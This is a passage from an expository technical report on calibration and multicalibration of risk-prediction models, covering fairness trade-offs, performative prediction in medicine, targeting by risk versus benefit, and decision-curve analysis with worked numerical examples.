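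Multicalibration need not make a model less accurate, since every correction of a real gap between predicted and observed rates reduces squared error. But it does make the model more complex, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out, because each correction adds another rule.

### The cost in data

With a limited sample, some of the gaps will be noise. The algorithm makes this worse by choosing each check based on earlier results, so it can end up adjusting forecasts to fit quirks of the sample. Drawing new data for every check would solve this but waste a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead have the algorithm submit its current average forecast for a set of people. If that is close enough to the observed share, the algorithm receives only a pass. Otherwise, it receives the observed share with random noise added. These responses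 reveal very little about the particular people in the sample, so the algorithm can safely reuse their data.

The number of cases the proof requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups calls for few extra cases. Halving the tolerance, however, takes about 45 times as many cases.

Later algorithms need less data, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes the best possible rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. Making multicalibration error ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many cases, compared with 100 times for ordinary calibration. Ordinary calibration needs fewer cases because a forecaster can estimate the base rate and give it to everyone. For a short, fixed list of groups, the same reduction in multicalibration error also takes only 100 times as many cases, because the forecaster can use the observed average for each combination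 of memberships. But ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, so there can still be many averages to estimate.

The algorithm that achieves this rate picks its forecasts partly at random, so a doctor who ran it twice on the same patient could get two different risk estimates. The rate also applies to an error that weights each group by its size. Forecasts for a group that makes up 1% of the population could be off by 50 percentage points and add only half a percentage point to that error.

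### One set of forecasts for many decisions

Developers often don't know what decisions people will make with a model, or how bad each kind of mistake will be. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) builds on a result about this problem, known as omniprediction, that Parikshit Gopalan and others had proved shortly before. An omnipredictor is a single set of forecasts defined relative to a class of models, such as all small decision trees, and a family of loss functions, which weigh mistakes differently. For each loss function, a simple adjustment of the forecasts achieves a loss almost as low as that of the best model in the class for that loss. For a choice between treating and not treating, the adjustment is to treat when the forecast is above the decision threshold. Gopalan and others proved that forecasts multicalibrated on a class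 of models are omnipredictors for that class, for all convex loss functions that meet some mild conditions.

The reason is simple for a yes-or-no decision with perfect multicalibration. Among people with a forecast of 20%, any rule in the class might treat some and not others. But multicalibration ensures that the risk is 20% in both groups, so the same action is best for both and the rule gains nothing by separating them. This goes further than the best-response theorem, because the rival rules can now use everything in a person's record. In the opening example, "treat only the second half" beats acting on the flat forecast, but it can't beat acting on forecasts that are multicalibrated on the two halves.

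Finding an omnipredictor takes about as much computation as finding the best model for a single loss function, which Hullman calls somewhat surprising. But the guarantee is relative to a class of models, so if every model in the class is poor, an omnipredictor could be poor too. Hullman doubts that communicating uncertainty is as easy as using a multicalibrated model, as she has heard several theorists suggest. Her reasons are that multicalibration needs a lot of data when there are many possible diagnoses or patient characteristics, and that there have been few experiments. She also cites medical researchers who consider calibration for every combination of patient characteristics utopian.

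### Why error rates still differ

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated within each group, it can make far more mistakes about one group than another. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people, with a threshold of 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% forecast | 750 | 250 |
| People with a 60% forecast | 250 | 750 |
| Base rate | 30% | 50% |
| Share of flagged people who have the event | 60% | 60% |
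| Share of people without the event who get flagged | 14% | 60% |
| Share of people with the event who don't get flagged | 50% | 10% |

A 60% forecast means the same thing in both groups, but people who won't have the event are over four times as likely to be flagged if they are in Group B.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that no cleverer model could avoid this kind of conflict. Let a be the average forecast among people who will have the event and b the average among those who won't. In a calibrated group the overall average forecast equals the base rate p, so pa + (1 − p)b = p, and therefore

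p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a).

Two groups with the same a and the same b must have the same base rate, unless prediction is perfect (a is 1 and b is 0). In the table, a is 40% for Group A and 56% for Group B. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no flags around the same time. If flagged people have the event equally often in both groups but the base rates differ, the two error rates in the table can't both be the same across the groups unless prediction is perfect.

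Their work helped explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who didn't go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Both could be right, because the recorded rate of reoffending was higher among Black defendants. (Recorded reoffending also depends on whom the police arrest, and calibrating a score to those records does nothing to correct for that.)

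Hébert-Johnson and colleagues favor calibration over equal error rates in many cases. They imagine a forecaster who gives every day an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days out of ten in the first and two out of ten in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain, while the other city's sunny days were given only 20%. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. The researchers accept that equal error rates may be the better aim where past discrimination caused the difference in base rates.

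Equalising the rates can make decisions worse. To bring Group B's false positive rate down to Group A's 14%, a decision-maker could flag only 179 of the 750 people with a 60% forecast, chosen at random. The share of Group B's events that go unflagged would rise from 10% to 79%, and the net gain would fall from 150 true positives to 36.

Someone who wants more equal error rates can still start from multicalibrated forecasts. Globus-Harris and colleagues show how to adjust the forecasts afterwards, using thresholds that depend on which groups a person belongs to. The result is about as accurate as the best model in the class that meets the same limits on error rates. They recommend this over building the limits in during training, because people can later tighten, relax or drop the limits without training a new model. But the method requires using group membership in the decision, which is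 sometimes illegal, as with race in American consumer lending.

### Calibrated redlining

Scores that are calibrated within racial groups can also be used to discriminate deliberately. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel illustrated this in 2018 with redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. In their example, a lender scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their incomes and credit histories.

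In a hypothetical example, a lender scores applicants by the average default risk in their neighbourhood and refuses anyone who scores above 20%. In neighbourhood X, every applicant has a 10% risk. In neighbourhood Y, half have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, so everyone there scores 30%, although income would distinguish the two halves. Y is home to 800 of 1,000 minority applicants and 200 of 1,000 majority applicants. Within each neighbourhood, risk doesn't depend on race, so the scores are perfectly calibrated for both racial groups. But the lender refuses 400 of the 600 minority applicants whose risk is really 10%, and only 100 of the 900 such majority applicants.

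Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that does something similar out of laziness. It focuses on modelling the customers who bring in the most money, and assigns everyone in a poorer community the same low probability of repaying.

Checking for multicalibration would reveal the miscalibration in both lenders' scores if C included groups defined by income, because higher earners in Y are scored at 30% but default at a rate of 10%. It wouldn't help if the lender never collected incomes or got to choose C. It also doesn't help when a model predicts the wrong outcome, such as medical bills instead of illness.

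### Telling error from noise

Researchers usually report the calibration error of the worst group. With many groups, that error can be mostly noise. If a forecast of 20% is exactly right, the share of people in a group of 10,000 who experience the outcome will typically be within half a percentage point of 20%. In a group of 25 people, it will typically be off by around 8 points. Among 100 such small groups, the worst will probably be off by 20 points or so, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

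Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, compare each group's error with what chance alone would produce. Within each group, they find the range of forecasts where the predicted and actual numbers of events differ most, and divide that difference by the group's size. They then divide the result by the standard deviation expected from chance if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and take the highest value across groups. They also propose generating the groups automatically by repeatedly splitting the data at the median of a randomly chosen characteristic.

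Weighting each group's error by roughly the square root of the group's size makes it much harder for a tiny group to come out worst by luck, but a tiny group with a real problem may also go unnoticed. A 20-point error in a group with 1% of the population counts about as much as a 2-point error across everyone. That is reasonable for an engineer deciding what to fix first, but it doesn't help a patient in the small group who gets the wrong treatment.

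### Tests on real data

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. Models with good overall calibration tended to be well calibrated within groups too. The following figures are for the worst-calibrated group in an American survey of medical spending. They use a smoothed version of ECE, and lower is better.

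| Model | Uncorrected | Hébert-Johnson algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

The algorithm greatly improved the two badly calibrated models but did not help the other three. Ordinary isotonic regression did almost as well for naive Bayes. Oddly, the algorithm reached exactly 0.104 every time. Hansen and colleagues tried reserving up to 100% of the training data for its corrections, so the best setting probably left none for training the original model. That would also explain why the neural network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%.

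This trade-off also appeared with a neural network on mortgage data. Holding back 40% of the training data gave the best calibration in the worst group, but holding back 10% gave the best accuracy, about 2% higher. Multicalibration algorithms were more useful for large image and language models, where there was more data to spare.

In 2021 Noam Barda and colleagues applied the approach to much larger datasets, using records from the Israeli health organisation Clalit to recalibrate two established risk scores, one for cardiovascular disease and one for bone fractures. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* lists over a million people for each score, grouped by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Recalibration reduced the variance across groups in the ratio between predicted and observed events by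 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and 95.7% for the fracture score, and it hardly changed the AUCs. However, the researchers included only groups of at least 5,000 people, and they tested the corrected scores on other Clalit patients but not at any other institution.

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of groups affected the results. The study used data from two Boston emergency departments to predict which patients would need a hospital bed, and measured the average ECE across combinations of race, ethnicity and gender. In the larger dataset, of 160,016 visits, the average ECE was 0.083 without any correction. It fell to 0.074 when the algorithm treated race and gender groups separately, and to 0.065 when it used their combinations. In the other dataset, from a children's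 hospital, the figures were 0.111, 0.086 and 0.080. The models' overall ability to distinguish patients who needed a bed from those who didn't stayed about the same.

The algorithm skipped any group that made up less than 0.1% of the sample. Only 28 of the 22,222 visits to the children's hospital were by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, so when those visits were split by gender, at least one of the two groups was too small for the algorithm to correct.

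Simpler methods are sometimes good enough. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports on a model in use at a large New York hospital system. Logistic recalibration, which is closely related to Platt scaling, improved the model's calibration overall and across patient groups and did better than just moving all the forecasts up or down.

Unlike these methods, the multicalibration algorithm can work from published group averages. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes how developers without individual-level data on COVID-19 deaths used it to adjust an existing model until it matched the reported death rates for each age group and sex. They had planned to do the same for people with particular illnesses but didn't trust the published figures for those groups.

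The largest test comes from Meta. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that doesn't need a list of groups. The user only chooses which characteristics matter, such as age and country. To find regions where the model's forecast is wrong, the algorithm trains decision trees to predict the outcome from those characteristics and the current forecast. It then adjusts the forecasts and repeats the process until the results on separate validation data stop improving.

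On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the measure that Guy and colleagues proposed by an average of 56% across a large set of automatically generated groups, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the Hébert-Johnson algorithm. These results look much better for multicalibration than those of Hansen and colleagues, but Tax and colleagues corrected only logistic regression models, which left a lot for decision trees to improve, and most of their datasets were far larger. MCGrad reduced the error by 3% on the medical spending survey, which had about 11,000 people, and by 93% on a census dataset of 3.2 million.

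Tax and colleagues also tested MCGrad on models in use at Meta. In live comparisons on 27 models that already had Platt scaling, the MCGrad version did significantly better on 24, as measured by the metric each model's owners had chosen. In a separate test of 120 models, ECE improved for 86% of them, but it rose by at least 8% in the worst-affected tenth. In a later test of 65 models, it rose by at least 26% in the worst-affected tenth. MCGrad has a safeguard that is supposed to leave a model unchanged if the algorithm can't improve it. When Tax and colleagues looked into some of the failures, they traced most of them to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations. The safeguard works only if the validation data resemble the cases the model is later used on.

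These tests measured the quality of forecasts but not of the decisions people made with them. They also required knowing each person's outcome in the test data. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to test and correct forecasts without knowing every outcome. Suppose a hospital has a sample of confirmed cases of a disease and a sample of patients whose status is unknown, and knows that 10% of all patients have the disease. If 30% of the confirmed cases are smokers with forecasts between 20% and 30%, then smokers who have the disease and a forecast in that range should make up 3% of all patients. The hospital can compare that figure with the share its forecasts imply. This assumes that the confirmed cases are typical of all cases. If doctors miss the disease more often in one group, the method will underestimate that group's risk, and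 so will any forecasts the hospital corrects with it.

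## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

The best-response theorem assumes that acting on a forecast doesn't affect the event being forecast. It therefore applies to carrying an umbrella, which doesn't change the chance of rain, but not to most medical treatments, which doctors give to change the patient's outcome.

A model trained on past records forecasts what will happen if current practice continues. If a share π of a group of patients got a treatment, the group's recorded survival rate is

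π × (survival with treatment) + (1 − π) × (survival without it).

A calibrated model gets this total right, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs the difference between the two survival rates. A recorded rate of 50% could occur whether the treatment saves many lives in the group, does nothing, or does harm.

### A harmful model with a rising AUC

Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The therapy has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The centre reserves it for the patients with the longest expected survival, and researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of surviving. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients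 it would help most.

Suppose 500 patients have slow tumours and 500 have fast ones. Among patients with slow tumours, 70% survive with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. The centre treats patients whose forecast chance of survival is above 50%, and later retrains the model on its new records.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model | After retraining |
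|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast survival, slow and fast | 70%, 40% | 70%, 40% | 70%, 20% |
| Actual survival, slow and fast | 70%, 40% | 70%, 20% | 70%, 20% |
| Survivors | 550 | 450 | 450 |
| ECE (points) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.205 | 0.185 |

Using the model causes 100 more deaths, yet the AUC and the Brier score both improve. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of the dead who had fast ones. Withholding radiotherapy moves 100 patients with fast tumours from the survivors to the dead, which raises both shares.

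Retraining the model on the new records restores its calibration but makes the harm harder to undo. No patients with fast tumours get radiotherapy any more, so the records can't show that it would have helped them. If the centre had treated only the fast tumours, it would have halved the number of treatments and still had all 550 survivors.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if a group of patients does worse under the new policy than under the old one. They call a model and its threshold self-fulfilling if the model's AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on its predictions. The radiotherapy model meets both definitions. In simulations that didn't assume extreme treatment effects, they found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

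The example is hypothetical, but doctors do sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. One purpose of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is to avoid overtreating patients who are expected to do badly anyway. A similar policy could harm a group that has had poor care in the past. An accurate model would forecast poor outcomes for them, and doctors who therefore withheld treatment as futile would make those outcomes more likely.

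The AUC can also rise because patients are doing better. If a hospital that used to treat nobody starts giving an effective treatment to patients with a good prognosis, those patients do even better, and the gap between them and patients with a poor prognosis widens. Interpreting a change in the AUC requires knowing whom the hospital treated before.

### What a loss of calibration means

In the radiotherapy example, calibration fails as soon as the centre changes its policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this has to happen whenever the change affects outcomes. For each group of patients, the change in the outcome rate is

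(new policy − old policy) × (rate with treatment − rate without it),

where a policy counts as 1 if the group gets the treatment and 0 if it doesn't. For fast tumours this is (0 − 1) × (40% − 20%), or −20 points. A model that was calibrated beforehand stays calibrated only if the product is zero for every group. Either the group's treatment hasn't changed, or the treatment makes no difference to it. So in this setting a calibrated model can't harm patients and remain calibrated unless someone retrains it.

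A calibrated model can't remain calibrated if acting on its predictions improves people's outcomes. Take 1,000 people who have never had cholesterol-lowering drugs, half with a 30% risk of a heart attack and half with a 10% risk. A clinic uses a calibrated model to give the drugs to everyone above 25%, which cuts the risk of the higher-risk half to 20% and prevents 50 heart attacks. The model's 30% forecast is now 10 points too high, and its AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.60. Both measures worsened because the treatment worked, so a clinic that judged the model by them might withdraw a model that was helping patients.

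Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. That is too strong when treatment has drawbacks that the predicted outcome doesn't include. If the centre had used its forecasts to treat only fast tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 40%, and the model would have stayed perfectly calibrated. But 500 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

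The theorem also assumes a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the old policy treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the new policy treats the two groups differently, each group has its own forecast. Real models often give the same forecast to different kinds of patients, and then gains and losses can cancel. For example, two equally large groups might both have a 40% survival forecast when everyone gets a treatment. If withdrawing it lowers survival to 20% in one group and raises it to 60% in the other, the forecast is still calibrated, even though survival changed in both groups. With more features, a forecast that stays calibrated still implies that the average outcome among patients given that forecast hasn't changed.

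Calibration can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a new mix of patients or a change in other treatments. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore object to American and European regulators' plans to monitor medical AI mostly by its predictive performance. They argue that what matters is how treatments and patients' outcomes have changed.

### When retraining settles, and on what

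A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced a general framework for this problem in machine learning. A forecast that nobody sees or acts on does not change the outcome, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that performativity occurs whenever a model makes predictions about people.

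The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast could make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, worked out when a public forecast could still be right. Let R(p) be the probability of the event after people have reacted to the forecast p. The forecast is right if R(p) = p.

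A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), illustrates Simon's argument by plotting R(p) inside a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, R is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. The line must therefore touch the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point is right.

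When a decision depends on a threshold, the actual risk can jump as the forecast crosses it. In the cholesterol example, the clinic treats people whose forecast is above 25%. The higher-risk half has a 20% risk with treatment and a 30% risk without it, so no single forecast is right for them. If the clinic retrained its model every year, a forecast of 30% would lead it to treat these people and record a 20% risk. The next model would then forecast 20%, and the clinic would stop treating them and record 30% again.

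*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who can randomise can make calibrated, and even multicalibrated, forecasts in cases like this, and that algorithms can find them efficiently. Here, the model could give half of the higher-risk people, chosen at random, a forecast of 25% and the other half very slightly more. Only the second half would get the drugs, so the average risk across both halves would be 25%. The forecasts would pass any check that doesn't separate values so close together, but the clinic would leave half of these people untreated. It would prevent more heart attacks by keeping the outdated forecast of 30%, even though that forecast would be wrong every year.

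In other cases, more than one forecast would come true if it were made. If the radiotherapy centre treated only patients whose forecast chance of survival was above 30%, a 40% forecast for fast tumours would lead to treatment and 40% survival, while a 20% forecast would lead to no treatment and 20% survival. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, so checking calibration wouldn't show which one saves more lives.

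*Performative Prediction* calls a model stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. This is a weak standard, because other models would have produced different data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models produce the largest possible error. Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts can be just as bad. In his example, the event's probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. Forecasting almost exactly 50% is approximately calibrated, but it makes the event about as likely as not, with an average squared error of about 0.25. A forecast of 0% or 100% would be off by one percentage point but would make the outcome nearly certain, with an average squared error of only 0.01.

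A model with the lowest possible error may still not help anyone, since a bad outcome can be very predictable. Perdomo notes that a developer can instead score a model by how often the desired outcome occurs.

### Targeting by risk and by benefit

Many institutions give help to the people at the highest risk of a bad outcome. This is the best use of limited help only if those people also benefit most from it.

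*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tested this using experiments with more than 53,000 community college students in New York. The colleges sent randomly chosen students texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Because the colleges chose whom to remind at random, Athey and colleagues could estimate what would have happened if only half of the students, chosen in various ways, had received reminders.

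| Half of students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | Under a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
| Largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effects according to a simple model based on predicted risk | 75% |

Choosing the students who seemed to need help most raised the overall application rate from 36.5% to only about 38.5%, which was worse than choosing at random. Choosing with the causal forest raised it to 41.2%. Students who were unlikely to apply were also unlikely to respond. Some had already dropped out of college, and those students responded less on average.

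A causal forest is a machine-learning method that estimates effects directly. It builds thousands of decision trees, each splitting the students into groups whose responses to the reminder differ as much as possible. It then compares reminded and unreminded students who often fall in the same group. To avoid overstating the method's performance, Athey and colleagues tested each model only on students whose data had not been used to train it.

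The simple model started from each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder and assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor. If that factor were 1.35, a reminder would raise a 5% chance by 1.6 percentage points, a 50% chance by 7.4 points, and a 95% chance by 1.2 points, so students who are close to undecided would gain the most. The 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows of the table overlap (60% to 77% and 67% to 84%), so the simple model's lead is less certain than the advantage both have over random choice.

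The causal forest's estimates were miscalibrated. Actual differences in effect between students were only about 55% to 79% as large as it predicted, but ranking students by its estimates still beat choosing them at random. A miscalibrated estimate of benefit was more useful here than a prediction of risk. The choice of whom to remind mattered little in practice, though, because the colleges could have reminded everyone. Reminders are cheap, and Athey and colleagues found no sign that they put anyone off applying.

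Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa reported a much larger advantage in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach* (2023). They used data on 10,672 participants from two trials that had randomly assigned people to intensive or standard blood-pressure treatment. Among people with a systolic pressure of at least 130, intensive treatment lowered the three-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event by 1.65 percentage points. The reduction was 9.36 points among people a causal forest predicted would benefit, compared with 2.23 points among people with a predicted ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 20%.

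The 9.36-point figure is hard to believe. The forest predicted that four fifths of the participants would benefit, but across all participants intensive treatment lowered the risk by only 1.6 points, from 9.3% to 7.7%. For both the 9.36 and the 1.6 to be right, the treatment would have had to raise the risk of the remaining fifth by about 30 points. The forest's predictions may reflect chance differences rather than real benefit. The researchers say the approach still needs to be validated.

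### When risk is a fair guide

Targeting treatment by predicted risk works well if the treatment removes the same fraction of everyone's risk. A treatment that removes a quarter of it lowers a 40% risk by 10 percentage points and a 4% risk by only 1. (Giving every true positive equal credit, as net benefit does, relies on the same assumption.) Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept that cholesterol-lowering drugs are expected to help high-risk patients most. But for a decision threshold to work, the predicted risk has to be the patient's risk without treatment. If many people in the training data were already taking the drugs, the model will underestimate that risk.

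One of the two blood-pressure trials also gives this view some support. *Triglyceride-glucose index, CKM stage, and absolute benefit of intensive blood pressure control* found limited evidence that the treatment's relative effect varied with the stage of patients' heart, kidney and metabolic disease. The clearest sign of a larger absolute benefit was in deaths from any cause among patients at the most advanced stage who also scored high on a marker of insulin resistance. The researchers call this pattern exploratory, and it was less consistent for cardiovascular events.

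The simple student model helps explain why targeting people by risk can work in medicine and fail for reminders. If an intervention changes everyone's odds by the same factor, its benefit grows with risk until the risk is around 50%, then shrinks. Many preventive treatments are for people whose risk is well below 50%. But the average student had a 63% risk of missing the deadline, so targeting the highest-risk half meant choosing many students whom a reminder was unlikely to help.

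### What estimating benefit requires

Nobody can observe how much a treatment benefits one person, because each person either gets it or doesn't. Researchers have to compare similar people instead. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) lists three assumptions that this comparison usually requires.

- Exchangeability: among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who got the treatment would otherwise have fared the same, on average, as those who didn't.
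- Positivity: people of every kind had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it.
- Consistency: the outcome recorded for a treated person is the one that the treatment in question would produce.

Random assignment ensures the first two. In ordinary records, the sickest patients often get the most treatment, which can make a good treatment look harmful. The radiotherapy centre's records violate positivity because at first every patient with a fast-growing tumour got radiotherapy, and later none did. Neither period's records can therefore show its effect, however many patients they cover. Comparing the two periods would suggest that radiotherapy helps, but other changes in care could also explain the difference.

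Estimating effects also takes far more data than estimating risks. With 1,000 students, a college can estimate an application rate of about 37% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If it reminds half of them, the standard error for the reminder's average effect is about 3 points. The standard error is about 6 points for the difference in effect between two equal halves, such as older and younger students, which is almost as large as the whole effect of the reminders in 2017. Reducing that error to 1.5 points would take 16,000 students. The simple student model did so well because it took the detailed differences between students from a risk prediction, which is easy to learn, and used the experiment only to estimate how that risk relates to benefit.

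Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict each patient's outcome under each available treatment, or the difference in outcome between treatments. They suggest testing whether such a model helps by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

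## Decision-curve analysis of recorded cases

Studies of medical prediction models usually rely on records of past patients rather than experiments. For each patient, researchers have the model's predicted probability of an event and a record of whether it happened. Decision-curve analysis uses these data to estimate whether acting on the model would do more good than treating everyone or treating no one.

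Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin (2006) proposed the method in *Decision curve analysis*. The usual measures of accuracy ignored the consequences of errors, and a full decision analysis often required researchers to collect extra information. Their example was whether surgeons removing a cancerous prostate should also remove all of the seminal vesicles, two small glands nearby. The cancer may have spread to these glands, but a pathologist can confirm this only after the operation. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* (Talluri and Shete, 2016) explains that leaving the tips of the glands in place protects the patient's continence. However, any cancer left behind may come back. The level of risk that justifies removing the whole glands depends partly on which outcome the patient and surgeon fear more.

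### Net benefit

The method scores a policy by its net benefit. For n patients and a decision threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t).

The weight on false positives follows from the threshold. Suppose a doctor's threshold is 5%, meaning that treating and not treating seem equally good at that risk. Among 100 patients at that risk, 5 need the treatment and 95 don't, so the total benefit to the 5 must equal the total harm to the 95. One false positive therefore cancels 5/95, or 1/19, of a true positive. This is the same ratio of harm to benefit that determined the threshold, so an analyst who knows the threshold needs no other information about harms and benefits.

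Take 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will have the event, and a threshold of 5%.

| Policy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.053 |
| Treat 300 flagged patients, 80 with the event | 80 | 220 | 0.068 |
| Treat 300 flagged patients, 60 with the event | 60 | 240 | 0.047 |

A net benefit of 0.068 is equivalent to finding 68 true positives per 1,000 patients with no false positives. A hospital that treats everyone would do worse by adopting the model in the last row, even though the model is far better than chance, finding 60% of the events by flagging 30% of the patients. Per 1,000 patients, it would spare 660 a needless treatment but miss 40 who needed one. At this threshold each miss is as bad as 19 needless treatments, so the 40 misses are as bad as 760 needless treatments.

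Where treating everyone is normal practice, it can be more natural to count the treatments avoided. The better model spares 680 patients needless treatment but misses 20 who need it. Each miss offsets 19 avoided treatments, so the net benefit is equivalent to 300 fewer needless treatments per 1,000 patients. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) calls this version the net benefit for the untreated. It notes that the same model has the highest net benefit at a given threshold in both versions, although the gap between two models can look much larger in one than in the other.

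### Reading the curve

Since people's thresholds differ, analysts calculate net benefit at many thresholds and plot it as a curve. The table lists these values for the three-group model from the start of this report (5%, 20% and 60%, with a base rate of 15%) and for its exaggerated version (1%, 20% and 90%). The figures are net true positives per 1,000 patients, and treating no one always has a net benefit of 0.

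| Threshold | Treat everyone | Calibrated model | Exaggerated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 124 | 124 | 111 |
| 10% | 56 | 89 | 89 |
| 30% | −214 | 43 | 43 |
| 50% | −700 | 20 | 20 |
| 70% | −1,833 | 0 | −33 |

The net benefit of treating everyone starts near the base rate and crosses zero where the threshold equals the base rate. Below that threshold the policy to beat is treating everyone, and above it, treating no one. The calibrated model never has a lower net benefit than either policy. The exaggerated model matches the calibrated one in the middle of the range, but it is worse than treating everyone at a threshold of 3% and worse than treating no one at 70%.

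Usually only part of a decision curve matters. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) use the example of men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker that can indicate prostate cancer. They stop the curve at a threshold of 20% because they think it would be unreasonable for any patient or doctor to demand a higher risk of aggressive cancer before accepting a biopsy. In their invented data, using a model to choose whom to biopsy is better than biopsying every man, except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, so they would recommend the model.

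A common mistake is to find the thresholds where a model looks best and advise patients to use those. The harms of false positives and false negatives should determine the threshold before anyone checks whether the model helps. A higher point on one part of a curve also doesn't mean that the model is more useful there than elsewhere, because the weight on false positives changes with the threshold.

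### Event rates above and below the threshold

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, restates both comparisons as simple event rates. Let s be the share of patients the model flags, and r the event rate among them. True positives are then a share sr of all patients, and false positives a share s(1 − r). Substituting these into the formula gives

net benefit = sr − s(1 − r) × t/(1 − t) = s(r − t)/(1 − t).

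This is positive exactly when r is above t, so using the model is better than treating no one if the event rate among flagged patients is above the threshold.

The comparison with treating everyone works the same way. Treating everyone means also treating the patients the model doesn't flag. If their event rate is q, treating them changes net benefit by (1 − s)(q − t)/(1 − t), so the model is better than treating everyone when q is below the threshold t. In the earlier example with a 5% threshold, 20 of the 700 patients unflagged by the better model have events, a rate of 2.9%. For the worse model the count is 40, or 5.7%, so using it is worse than treating everyone.

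A calibrated model meets both conditions, apart from ties and chance, as the best-response theorem implies. The event rate in each group equals the group's average forecast, which is at least t for flagged patients and at most t for the rest. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues proved this no-harm result in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, where "harm" means a lower net benefit than one of the two default policies.

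Calibration can be defined at four levels. Mean calibration requires only that the average forecast match the base rate. Weak calibration also requires that forecasts, on the whole, be neither too extreme nor too close together, which analysts check by fitting a line to the log-odds. Moderate calibration is the ordinary sense of the term, in which events forecast at 20% happen 20% of the time. Strong calibration requires the forecast to match the actual risk for every combination of patient characteristics. The no-harm result requires moderate calibration, and a model with only weak calibration can still do harm.

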